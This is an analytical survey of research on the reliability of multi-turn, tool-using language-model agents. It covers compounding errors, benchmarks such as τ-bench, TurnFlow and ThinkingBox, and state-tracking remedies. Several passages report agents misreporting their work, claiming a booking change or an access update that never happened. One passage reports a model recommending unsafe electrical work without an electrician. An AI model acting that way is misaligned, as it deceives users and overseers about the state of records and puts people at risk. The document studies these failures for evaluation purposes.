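The decline from task 1 to task 4 is weak evidence that mistakes spread. Yu and colleagues wrote the later tasks to depend on earlier messages. For example, "How about Shanghai?" follows a question about the weather in Beijing. These tasks would be harder even for a model that had made no mistakes. Wrong arguments made up only 18% to 27% of the six models' errors. Most of the rest were bad decisions about whether to call a tool and which one to call.

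Newer models show the same gap between success rates on single requests and on whole conversations. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on 2,620 conversations, each with three linked requests. The first request is deliberately vague, such as when "the big game" is, so the agent has to find out which sport and team the user means. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 69.6% of single requests and 39.8% of whole conversations. If its errors were independent, it would complete about 34% of whole conversations.

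All nine models did worse on the follow-ups than on the opening request. Most of the drop came at the first follow-up, and Opus did slightly better on the second (68.6%) than on the first (65.4%). If errors accumulated steadily, scores would fall more evenly across the follow-ups. The grading may also cause part of the drop. The language model that grades each request is given only the tool results from that request, so a correct answer that reuses an earlier result can look unsupported.

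### Compounding as an untested explanation

When an agent with many steps does badly, compounding errors may not be the cause. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared three ways of turning a plain-language question about a program's code into a query for Joern, a code-analysis tool with its own query language. In the direct design, the model writes the query itself. In the JSON design, it fills in a JSON object, which ordinary code converts into a query. In the agentic design, it calls analysis tools in a loop and then writes an answer. With Qwen2.5 72B, the direct design answered 43.3% of questions correctly, the JSON design 58.3% and the agentic design 25.0%.

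The agent took 4.8 steps on average. Narasimhan calculates that even an assumed 90% accuracy per step would give only about 59% success, and argues that compounding fits the results. A 25% success rate would require about 75% accuracy per step, but the study didn't measure accuracy per step. If that accuracy, $p$, is free to vary, the formula can match almost any success rate.

Several other things could explain the agent's low score. In 8 of its 60 runs, it reached the limit of ten steps without answering. Sometimes it got the right result from a tool and then misreported it. The grader also compared the agent's written answer with the reference, but compared query results directly for the other designs. A looser match raised the agent's score to 35.0%. Two smaller models took only about three steps each and scored even lower, at 15.0%. Narasimhan acknowledges that the compounding hypothesis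 is "structural rather than experimentally isolated".

A better test varies only the number of steps and keeps the kind of step the same. FuncBenchGen comes closer to this. On its tasks requiring twenty calls, GPT-5 succeeded only about half as often as a constant error rate per call would predict from its success on tasks requiring five. But the longer tasks could also be deeper, so their steps were not equally hard.

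### When mistakes get corrected

The simple model treats every mistake as final. A slightly richer one lets the interaction move between a right state and a wrong state. At each step, a right state becomes wrong with probability $e$, and a wrong state becomes right again with probability $r$. If $w_n$ is the chance of being in the wrong state after $n$ steps, then

$$w_{n+1} = (1-r)\,w_n + e\,(1-w_n)$$

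The first term covers interactions that were already wrong and stayed wrong, and the second covers those that have just gone wrong. Starting from a right state, the solution is

$$w_n = \frac{e}{e+r}\left[1-(1-e-r)^n\right]$$

The table shows the share of interactions in a wrong state when $e = 0.05$.

| Steps | No recovery | $r = 0.2$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 15% | 9% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 9% |
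| 20 | 64% | 20% | 9% |
| 50 | 92% | 20% | 9% |

Nearly every long interaction ends up wrong without recovery, but with recovery the share of wrong interactions levels off at $e/(e+r)$, where $e$ is the error rate and $r$ is the recovery rate. Halving the error rate lowers that level as much as doubling the recovery rate does, from 20% to about 11% in the middle column. A developer who can't make an agent more accurate may therefore gain as much by making its mistakes easier to notice.

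Models recover from some errors because users correct them, as users did with ChatGPT in the 2023 human trial. Tools can also help when they return an error or an empty result.

At these rates, 40% of ten-step interactions contain at least one mistake, whether or not the agent later corrects it. To recover, the agent has to correct the mistake before it does something it can't undo. In the invented booking, an agent that has the wrong area can still correct it at turn 5. If it doesn't, it reserves a room in the wrong part of town at turn 6.

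The model also holds $e$ and $r$ constant, so a wrong state is as easy to leave after ten steps as after one. Experiments with real conversations suggest that language models often have trouble recovering from a wrong state.

### The same information at once or turn by turn

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions that models can usually follow and split each one into small pieces. In the turn-by-turn condition, a simulated user opens with the general request and then reveals at most one more piece per message. Because splitting an instruction also rewords it, a control condition gives the model all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list. Models scored about 95% as well on the list as on the original instruction, so the rewording did little harm.

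The study ran 15 models ten times on each instruction and condition, for more than 200,000 conversations. Across six kinds of task, models lost an average of 39% of their original score when the information came turn by turn. Two of the tasks, writing SQL queries and API calls, are close to an agent's work.

| Model | SQL, list | SQL, turn by turn | API calls, list | API calls, turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
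| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9% | 43.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.5% | 46.0% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 83.3% | 35.4% | 91.5% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.5% | 34.9% | 96.0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 31.5% | 97.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.7% | 25.9% | 83.0% | 45.5% |

Laban and Hayashi trace much of the loss to models that answer too early. A model that hasn't received all the requirements guesses the missing ones, writes a full solution, and builds on it instead of starting again when the user says something that doesn't fit. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting the instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

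Each simulated conversation continued until the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. This gave the model several chances to succeed in the turn-by-turn condition, but a model that replied to the last piece of information with a question got no further turn.

Laban and Hayashi also conclude that models lose more reliability than ability. They measure ability as a model's 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, which fell by 16%, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which rose by 112%. I would not rely on this distinction between ability and reliability, since four of the six tasks are scored only as pass or fail.

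An instruction that succeeds in two to eight of its ten runs receives the highest possible ability score and the lowest possible reliability score. A moderate drop in accuracy therefore appears almost entirely as a drop in reliability.

These models date from early 2025, but GPT 5.5 had similar trouble in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*.

*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) tested nine models on a task closer to tracking a belief state. The models had to extract the date, time and party size of a restaurant reservation, either from one direct request or from a conversation with small talk, changes of mind and mentions of other people's bookings. GPT-4o got all three details right in 100% of the direct requests and 86% of the conversations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 100% and 89%. Both models also chose the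 right tool easily, even in mixed conversations, but Qwen3 32B's accuracy at choosing tools fell from 100% to 47%.

Myung's conversations contain extra and conflicting material, so the drop reflects more than the effect of spreading information out. Length alone doesn't seem to be the cause. On a third task, which required the model to keep every answer to five sentences, accuracy was 40% in five-turn conversations, 15% in eight-turn ones and 25% in eleven-turn ones. Reservations with a change of mind had the lowest accuracy, at 85%, but those with small talk were close, at 86%.

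The reservation figures need some caution. Myung's significance test uses a pooled accuracy of 92.4% for the conversations, but the nine models' results average 86.1%. In the one reservation error the paper prints, the user asks for 7 pm and mentions that a friend booked for 6 pm, but the reference answer is 6 pm, so either the label is wrong or the columns are swapped.

### TurnFlow and the limits of a single prompt

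*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these comparisons, separates remembering what the user said from acting on it. Its 490 scenarios are conversations about everyday matters such as travel, food and business plans, in which the model gives advice and doesn't call tools. A simulated user reacts to the model's replies, and graders check only the final reply. Nine models passed between 42.9% and 59.6% of the scenarios, and Kimi K3 scored highest.

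Pass rates differ widely between types of scenario, which the overall averages don't show. In one type, constraints change during the conversation. For example, a user planning an anniversary dinner says that Sarah can eat dairy again and that Tom, who is allergic to shellfish, isn't coming. The model then has to check a menu against the restrictions that still apply. Models passed 92.0% of these scenarios on average. In another type, the request gradually grows beyond what the user has the resources to do. For example, a bakery with two part-time employees starts with a modest partnership and later asks for a plan for daily deliveries, catering and an online shop. Models should point out that the bakery can't do all this, and on average they did so in 24.6% of cases.

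Chen and colleagues then took conversations that a model consistently failed, put all the user's facts and the final question into one prompt, and ran the model again. As a control, they did the same with conversations that the model consistently passed. These tests used four models and an earlier version of the scenarios, so the first column of figures below isn't directly comparable with the others.

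| Type of scenario | Average pass rate, nine models | Failures that passed as one prompt | Passes that still passed as one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints change | 92.0% | 81.2% | 91.0% |
| Constraints from different turns must be combined | 57.4% | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| A hard rule overrides a preference | 57.2% | 54.7% | 73.0% |
| The request outgrows the user's means | 24.6% | 34.4% | 55.0% |
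| The plan itself needs rethinking | 25.0% | 1.6% | 13.6% |

Half of the 320 failures disappeared when the model received everything at once. For the top two types in the table, most failures therefore came from the conversation rather than the difficulty of the question.

In the bottom row, only 1 of 64 failures became a pass when the scenario was given as a single prompt, and only 3 of 22 passes remained passes. The single prompt seems to make these scenarios harder, perhaps because it removes the model's own earlier warnings about the plan. A model's previous replies can evidently help it as well as mislead it, and the low recovery rate may not mean that the scenarios are simply too hard.

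The 92.0% result is encouraging for state tracking. Current models can usually identify which of a user's constraints still apply, at least in conversations of about nine turns. They have more trouble following those constraints when the latest request conflicts with them.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Testing whether a model's own errors make it less accurate later requires controlling those errors. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that maps common words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3 32B without its reasoning mode, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

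Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model makes the right change to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so old mistakes don't count twice. Accuracy might instead have fallen because the model was confused by the text's growing length or by the mistakes in it.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by writing histories with the same length and format but different shares of wrong answers from the model. Even with a perfect history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed almost perfect over 100 turns when the history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.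 Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

In the two-state model, $e$ rises with each error and $r$ probably falls, so a developer who estimates an agent's error rate from short tests will underestimate it for long ones.

Reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Reasoning also lets a model carry out far more steps within one reply. When Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six without reasoning. GPT-5, with reasoning, handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. Under the simple model, that would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

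This seems to conflict with the results of Laban and Hayashi, in which the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models, but the tasks differ. In the adding task, the model always has everything it needs, so it can ignore its earlier answers and work from the words themselves. In the turn-by-turn conversations, it lacks information at first and fills the gaps with guesses. Reasoning doesn't supply the missing facts, and reasoning models wrote replies about a third longer, which gave them more chances to make assumptions.

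Another of Laban and Hayashi's tests measures how much the earlier conversation affects a model's score once the model has all the facts. At the end of a turn-by-turn conversation, the user restated every piece of information in one message. This raised GPT-4o's average over four tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when it got the same list with no earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini scored 66.5% with the earlier conversation and 84.4% without it. The final message was equivalent in both cases, so the difference of 14 to 18 points must come from the earlier conversation.

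Chen and colleagues moved conversations between models, using scenarios that one model passed and another failed. When the failing model received the successful model's whole conversation and wrote only the last reply, it passed 62.5% of the time. When a successful model took over a failed conversation, it failed 60.4% of the time. Models given their own earlier conversations never changed their result.

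The user's messages also account for some of this. When only those messages came from the other model's conversation, and the model wrote all its own replies, 45.8% of failures still became passes and 54.2% of passes became failures. The simulated user reacts to what the assistant says, so an early misstep also changes what the user asks next.

Evidence from ordinary agent tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled this pattern. In one example, an agent kept rewording the same useless search. But an agent may repeat a bad search because it has no better idea, rather than because its earlier attempts influenced it.

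### Asking the model to keep track or check itself

If earlier mistakes do harm by staying in the conversation, removing them should help. Sinha and colleagues tested this by showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns, and it stayed accurate for longer. This works for a running total because the latest total contains all the information needed for the next step. But a booking agent that saw only its last few messages could lose the price range a user gave earlier.

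Asking the models to check their work was less successful. Gemma 3 models that recalculated the total at every turn did better at first, but the extra text filled their context and accuracy collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models with reasoning hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check.

Chen and colleagues tested three similar remedies on four more recent models. The first told the model to keep track of the user's current requirements. The second had the model write a running summary in its replies, where it stayed visible for the rest of the conversation. The third had the model review its final reply before it was graded. The table gives each model's pass rate without a remedy, then the change in percentage points with each one. Model names follow *TurnFlow*. OAI-5.5 and GDM-3.1-Pro are apparently GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

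| Model | Pass rate, no remedy | Tracking instruction | Running summary | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAI-5.5 | 43.6% | +1.9 | +7.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.3% | −4.8 | −3.2 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 33.9% | +3.6 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
| GDM-3.1-Pro | 29.8% | −2.1 | 0.0 | −4.3 |
| Average | 37.2% | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

No remedy raised the average by more than 0.6 points. The gains for individual models are probably noise, because the percentages are consistent with samples of only roughly 50 to 60 scenarios per model. At that sample size, OAI-5.5's gain of 7.3 points amounts to four scenarios.

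A written record preserves whatever the model puts in it, including its misreadings. One model with the tracking instruction recorded the user's general liking for do-it-yourself work as a firm requirement, then recommended that the user replace a 200-amp electrical panel without an electrician. In another conversation, a summary listed the sale of something as settled, so the model planned the sale without asking whether it was necessary. When requests had grown beyond the user's means, models revised 60% of their first drafts, but none of the revisions turned a failure into a pass, because the model had already accepted the plan.

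## Whether the database ends up right, and how often

A wrong value in a database stays there until somebody finds it. In the invented booking, searching the wrong area or repeating a search is harmless apart from the extra tool call. Reserving the wrong hotel takes up a room, may charge a card and may require a fee to undo, and repeating a booking reserves two rooms.

A wrong write may raise no error, because the booking system has no record of what the user asked for. The agent may then report success. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room, away from the lifts. The agent looks up the reservation and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, which the guest discovers at check-in.

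### Grading by the final database

Final-state grading catches such failures because it checks the database rather than the agent's account of what it did. In one τ-bench task, a language model follows instructions to play a customer who wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the agent can't change the reservation, the customer wants it to cancel and rebook. The agent's policy forbids changing a basic economy ticket, or cancelling one more than 24 hours after booking. The customer booked a basic economy ticket 21 hours ago, so the agent has to refuse the change, cancel the ticket, and book the new flight. The grader compares the resulting database with one that contains exactly that cancellation and booking.

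Different calls can lead to the right result, as in BFCL's multi-turn tests. But checking only the final database can miss failures. If the right outcome is to change nothing, an agent that gives up can get the same score as one that correctly refuses. Zhao and colleagues found that an agent can also pass without getting the user's consent.

When τ-bench appeared in June 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. On *TAU-bench Airline*, a Princeton leaderboard that has stopped adding models, the best models of 2025 reached 56%. Scores are now much higher. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark into Japanese and also ran recent models on the English tasks. The table gives their English results, averaged over three attempts per task. The telecom tasks are the phone-support tests from τ²-bench.

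| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 82.5% | 88.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.3% | 85.7% | 92.7% |

Claude Fable 5 was tested only on the Japanese version, where it scored 90.7%, 84.5% and 99.4%. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to the companies hosting each model, published a newer run from 20 November 2026. GPT-5.1 had the highest score in that run, 80.0% on the τ²-bench airline tasks, which are derived from those of Yao and colleagues. OpenRouter uses these tasks to compare hosts rather than models because most models already do well on them.

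The benchmark's maintainers have therefore added harder tests. τ³-bench, the March 2026 successor to the original tasks by Yao and colleagues, includes the bank tasks of τ-knowledge and a set of live phone calls. Text agents solved about 85% of the customer-service tasks with reasoning and about 54% without it. Voice agents solved 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. They often misheard one letter of a name or email address, so they couldn't identify the caller and failed every later step.

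### Passing once and passing every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. pass^k, the probability of succeeding in all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task, helps to tell these apart. Experimenters run each of $M$ tasks $n$ times and count the successes $c_i$ on task $i$. They then estimate

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

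The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ attempts, and the top is the number of ways to pick $k$ successful ones. With 6 successes in 8 attempts and $k = 2$, the task contributes 15/28, or 54%.

Raising the average success rate $p$ to the power $k$ gives a different result unless every task is equally hard. For example, an agent that solves half of its tasks every time and each of the others half the time has an average success rate of 0.75.

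| $k$ | pass^k | $0.75^k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

As $k$ grows, pass^k settles at the share of tasks that the agent always solves, here one half. An agent that solved every task 75% of the time would follow the last column. The first agent is more useful to a business that can tell which tasks it always gets right. GPT-4o's early retail results were closer to the first pattern. Its pass^8 was a little under 25%, while an agent that solved every task at GPT-4o's average rate of 61% would have a pass^8 of only 2%.

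The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can run several candidate programs against tests and keep one that works. It is less useful for an agent working on a live database, because a failed attempt may already have cancelled an order. Benchmarks avoid this by restoring the database before each attempt, which a shop can't easily do.

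### ThinkingBox

ThinkingBox, which Microsoft released in August 2026, repeats each task 20 times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes its 507 tasks for five fictional organisations: an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. An agent gets 27 to 38 tools and a policy document of roughly 900 to 3,700 words. Tasks need four to nine actions on average, depending on the organisation.

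GPT-5.4 mini simulates the user, who starts with an incomplete request and gives other facts only when asked. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the records. Afterwards, a program compares the whole database with the required final state. In the quiet-room task, the preference must appear on the booking, and the support ticket must have the status "solved" and the right resolution. An agent fails if it records a different preference (a wrong effect), leaves the ticket open (a missing effect) or opens a second ticket (an extra effect).

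On 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final message. In the quiet-room task, the message has to include a warning that the room is subject to availability. On the other 477 tasks, an agent can misdescribe what it did and still pass.

Microsoft first reported results for 12 models, led by GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues have since extended the list to 18, nine of which appear below. The last column, pass^20, is the share of tasks that the model passed on all 20 attempts.

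| Model | Average | Passed at least once | Passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 84.6% | 3.6% |
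| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 56.2% | 13.8% |

Li and colleagues report a higher pass^20 for most of these models because they estimate it by raising each task's success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs then adds 0.36 to the total instead of nothing. This puts GPT-5.4 at 30.6%, although it passed all 20 runs on only 128 of the 507 tasks (25.2%). Their estimate separates weak models better, but it is biased upwards.

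Kimi K3 solved more tasks at least once than any other model, but it solved only about one in seven every time. GPT-6 Astra had almost the same average but was far more predictable. It got the same result in all 20 attempts on 378 tasks, compared with 99 for Kimi K3. A developer could run each task a few times to find most of the ones Astra tends to fail, then send those to a person. This is harder with Kimi K3 because it can fail on almost any task.

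Results also vary widely between organisations. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.6% of attempts for the shop but 8.3% for the car insurer. Coding ability predicts these scores poorly. Eight of the models scored within five points of each other on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, but their scores on ThinkingBox spanned 47 points.

### Failures that look finished

Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models and found that most looked successful. In 81%, the agent had called at least one tool that changes records and then closed the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool result also contained no error. A company that monitors only its agent's messages and calls would miss most of these failures.

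Of the failed attempts, 78% left a wrong value in some field of the database, 43% had an extra effect, and 25% had a missing effect. These overlap because one attempt can go wrong in several ways. The extra effects are a good reason to compare the whole database, since a grader that checked only for the requested change would miss a duplicate ticket.

In one failed run, a bank employee with read-only access to an admin panel asks for write access. The agent calls the tool that grants access and gets an error, because the employee already has access. It should revoke the old access, grant the new kind and record the change in a ticket. Instead it tells him it has updated his access.

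In another run, an insurance customer asks for more time to pay. Her tier allows two payment arrangements in 12 months, and a tool result shows that she has already had two. The agent copies this number into a ticket and then grants a third arrangement. Every call succeeds. The agent didn't apply the rule, even though it hadn't lost track of the number.

Li and colleagues sorted each failure into one of four groups. The table gives the average share for 14 models.

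| Group | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't recover from a tool error or failed lookup | 79.9% |
| A write succeeds but leaves the wrong state | 10.3% |
| The final reply is incomplete or premature | 7.0% |
| The agent never attempts the required write | 2.9% |

The first figure probably overstates the role of tool errors. The sorting program checks for an unrecovered error first, so an attempt with both such an error and a wrong value counts only in the top row. Models averaged between one and three tool errors per attempt, so that rule has many chances to apply. The Microsoft article recommends that agents change their plan after a failed action and verify the records before reporting success. Both would have helped in the admin-panel case, but verifying the record would not have helped the insurance customer, because the agent had made exactly the change it intended.

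### Whether consistency has kept up

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that can browse the web and open files. They ran every task five times. Where the settings allowed, they made the model always choose its most probable token, but results still varied between runs. They attributed the variation to causes such as rounding differences and server load.

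If $\hat{p}_t$ is the success rate on task $t$ and there are $T$ tasks, their measure of outcome consistency is

$$C = \frac{\sum_t \left[1 - 4\hat{p}_t(1-\hat{p}_t)\right]}{T}$$

A task adds 1 to the consistency score if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0.36 if it passes four times out of five. The overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness to rephrased requests and technical faults, and how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Over the two years, this overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, much less than average success did. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. The agents handled failing tools better than rephrased requests.

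The study's online dashboard, *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives figures for 13 agents. It seems to use a formula that Rabanser and colleagues have since corrected. All 13 consistency scores are multiples of 1/26, so each is apparently the share of the 26 tasks on which every run had the same result. If so, the most accurate agent, with 83.1% average success, had the same result in every run on 20 tasks. Another agent, with 78.5% average success, did so on 13, so it can't have passed more than half of the tasks every time.

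An agent with a 32.1% average success rate got uniform results on 18 tasks, presumably because it reliably failed most of them. Both versions of the measure give high scores for consistent failure. When a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, it has improved, but its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Some of the lag therefore reflects partial progress on hard tasks. pass^k avoids this problem because it can't fall when the success rate on a task rises.

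Results for the newest models on ThinkingBox suggest that consistency can now improve without a higher average score. Claude Opus 5 has about the same average as GPT-5.4 but passed nearly twice as many tasks on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.6 Sol but passed 231 tasks on every attempt, compared with 82 for Sol. Astra is the safer evidence because Li and colleagues couldn't verify the settings of the Claude models in their coding test, where Claude Opus 4.6 returned five identical programs for 122 of 164 problems. Rabanser and colleagues' study included neither Astra nor Opus 5, so its finding of slow progress may already be out of date.

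### Tasks with wrong answers

Some of the apparent unreliability comes from errors in the tests. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. The dashboard's *Benchmark* page lists errors including wrong passenger details, answers that cancel flights in violation of the policy, and requests for dates in the past.

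The best score on the old Princeton leaderboard was 56%, or 28 of 50 tasks, though only 26 of the tasks have no known errors. The models of 2025 were probably closer to the highest achievable score than their results suggested, but they may not have reached it, because agents sometimes pass a faulty task. In December 2025, the maintainers removed a whole type of agent from the leaderboard after finding test tasks among the worked examples in that agent's prompt.

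τ³-bench brought in corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, many from outside audits, including work by Amazon and Anthropic. Yano and colleagues still found and repaired 6 invalid airline tasks and 12 invalid retail tasks, about a tenth of each set. In one, the user wanted a flight of at most three hours, and the reference answer booked one of seven and a half. In others, the user had several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent could pass only by guessing.

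A few invalid tasks can account for most of a strong model's failures. On the English airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 27.8% of its attempts at the six invalid tasks and 95.1% of its attempts at the 41 that needed no change. By those figures, the six invalid tasks produced 13 of its 19 failures. The share in retail was much smaller, at 15 of 64. Yano and colleagues looked for invalid tasks mainly among those that GLM-5.2 had failed at least twice in three attempts, so they could easily have missed invalid tasks that agents pass by mistake.

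Reviewers checked every ThinkingBox task by hand, but at least one is debatable. A customer asks for the status of a support ticket about a missing parcel, the agent finds the ticket and reports its status, and the customer says that solves it. The attempt fails because the policy also required the agent to put the ticket on hold. A real employer might want that, but the customer got everything they asked for.

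### A scoring rule that hid failures

Yano and colleagues also found a flaw in how τ-bench averages its results. The software treated an empty reply or a malformed tool call as a technical fault rather than the agent's mistake. It retried the attempt up to three times and, if the fault persisted, left it out of the average. Yano and colleagues changed the rule to count these attempts as failures.

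| Model | Airline: old rule | New rule | Retail: old rule | New rule | Telecom: old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 93.3% | 28.7% | 85.3% | 50.9% | 98.7% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 77.3% | 74.0% | 86.7% | 72.2% | 96.5% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3% | 87.3% | 84.5% | 81.3% | 82.7% | 85.1% |

Under the old rule, the smallest of the 11 models had the best airline score, 93.3%, even though it ended 75 of its 150 airline attempts with an empty reply. Counting those 75 as failures would lower its score to about 47%, so much of the remaining drop probably comes from losing the extra tries. Strong models rarely give empty replies, and their scores hardly changed.

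A model can also score lower under the stricter rule for following the benchmark's own instructions. τ-bench's prompt includes an instruction to output JSON, and in Japanese some models, including Kimi K3, followed it so literally that they sent JSON to the customer. Kimi K3 scored 49.1% on the Japanese retail tasks, compared with 82.5% on the English ones. Yano and colleagues plan to remove the instruction.

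### Simulated users who get it wrong

An agent can also fail because the simulated user gives it wrong information or ignores instructions. Yano and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol assign a cause to each of the 174 failures by GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5 397B on the Japanese tasks. It attributed 94 to the agent, 62 to the simulated user and 18 to the evaluation software. The simulated user probably causes a smaller share of failures in English, because it follows its guidelines more faithfully in English than in Japanese.

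Li and colleagues checked 19,390 of the simulated user's messages in ThinkingBox. Two language models flagged 6.3% of them for claims that neither the user's instructions nor the conversation supported. Two people then reviewed 60 flagged and 60 unflagged messages. They confirmed about half of the flags and agreed with the models on all the unflagged messages, so the true rate may be nearer 3%.

The flagged share was 24% in conversations with GPT-5.2 and 1% with Grok 4.3. An agent's questions evidently affect how often the simulated user makes something up, so two agents with the same simulated user don't get equally reliable answers.

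In other ways the simulated users are too easy. ThinkingBox's user stays cooperative, never deliberately misremembers a fact and never changes its goal. An agent that handles all 507 tasks perfectly might still book a hotel in the north after a real customer has changed the request to one in the south.

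## Keeping the state outside the model and training models to use it

An agent that books a hotel in the north after the user has switched to the south has failed to use the correct area, even though it was in the conversation. A common remedy is explicit state, a written record of current values that ordinary software updates after each message and tool result. The developer then has to decide how strictly the record constrains the model. The table shows three options applied to turn 6 of the invented booking.

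| Use of the record | What happens at turn 6 | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shown as text | The prompt includes "area=south, pricerange=cheap, people=2, day=friday, stay=3" | The model overlooks the record and books Alder Lodge |
| Issued as an instruction | The prompt includes "The area is now south. Book Quayside Rooms." | The model disobeys |
| Enforced by code | Code looks up the hotel in the call and rejects Alder Lodge, which is in the north | The model never makes the right call |

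FuncBenchGen's list of known values and TurnFlow's running summaries are both text, so a model can ignore them. Dokme and Heck's controller edits the query directly, which is a stronger intervention than rejecting it. Constrained decoding also enforces a rule, but only about the form of a call.

*FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent's failed conversations, then chooses helper models whose added text counters the most common errors, for example by tracking what the user has said or extracting the relevant rules. With Qwen3 4B, the success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks was 34.6%, compared with 24.9% for ordinary function calling. The helpers provide policy reminders and tool suggestions as well as state, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the state.

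### One record, four levels of control

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared the options directly. Their agents manage a project of 5 to 18 steps, such as choosing a vendor or placing an order, over 44 turns. The user asks for steps out of order and cancels one partway through. The user also sets traps, such as mentioning a finished step again without ordering a repeat, or asking for a step whose prerequisites aren't complete. A project succeeds only if the agent carries out every permitted request exactly once and does nothing else.

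The record marks each step as to do, blocked, done or cancelled. A step becomes done only when the agent submits a valid booking for it, so a claim to have finished the work changes nothing. The agents worked under four conditions:

1. With the raw transcript, the agent has only the project plan and the conversation.
2. With the checklist, it also sees the exact status of every step after each user message.
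3. With the directive gate, a separate model call (the matcher) works out which step the user means. The software then adds one line about that step, such as "already DONE. Do not redo it".
4. With the enforcement gate, the agent gets the same line, and code also rejects any booking that the record forbids.

The table gives success rates on 128 ten-step projects per condition.

| Condition | Qwen3 235B, no reasoning | Qwen3 235B, reasoning | Qwen3.6 35B, no reasoning |
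|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directive gate | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Enforcement gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

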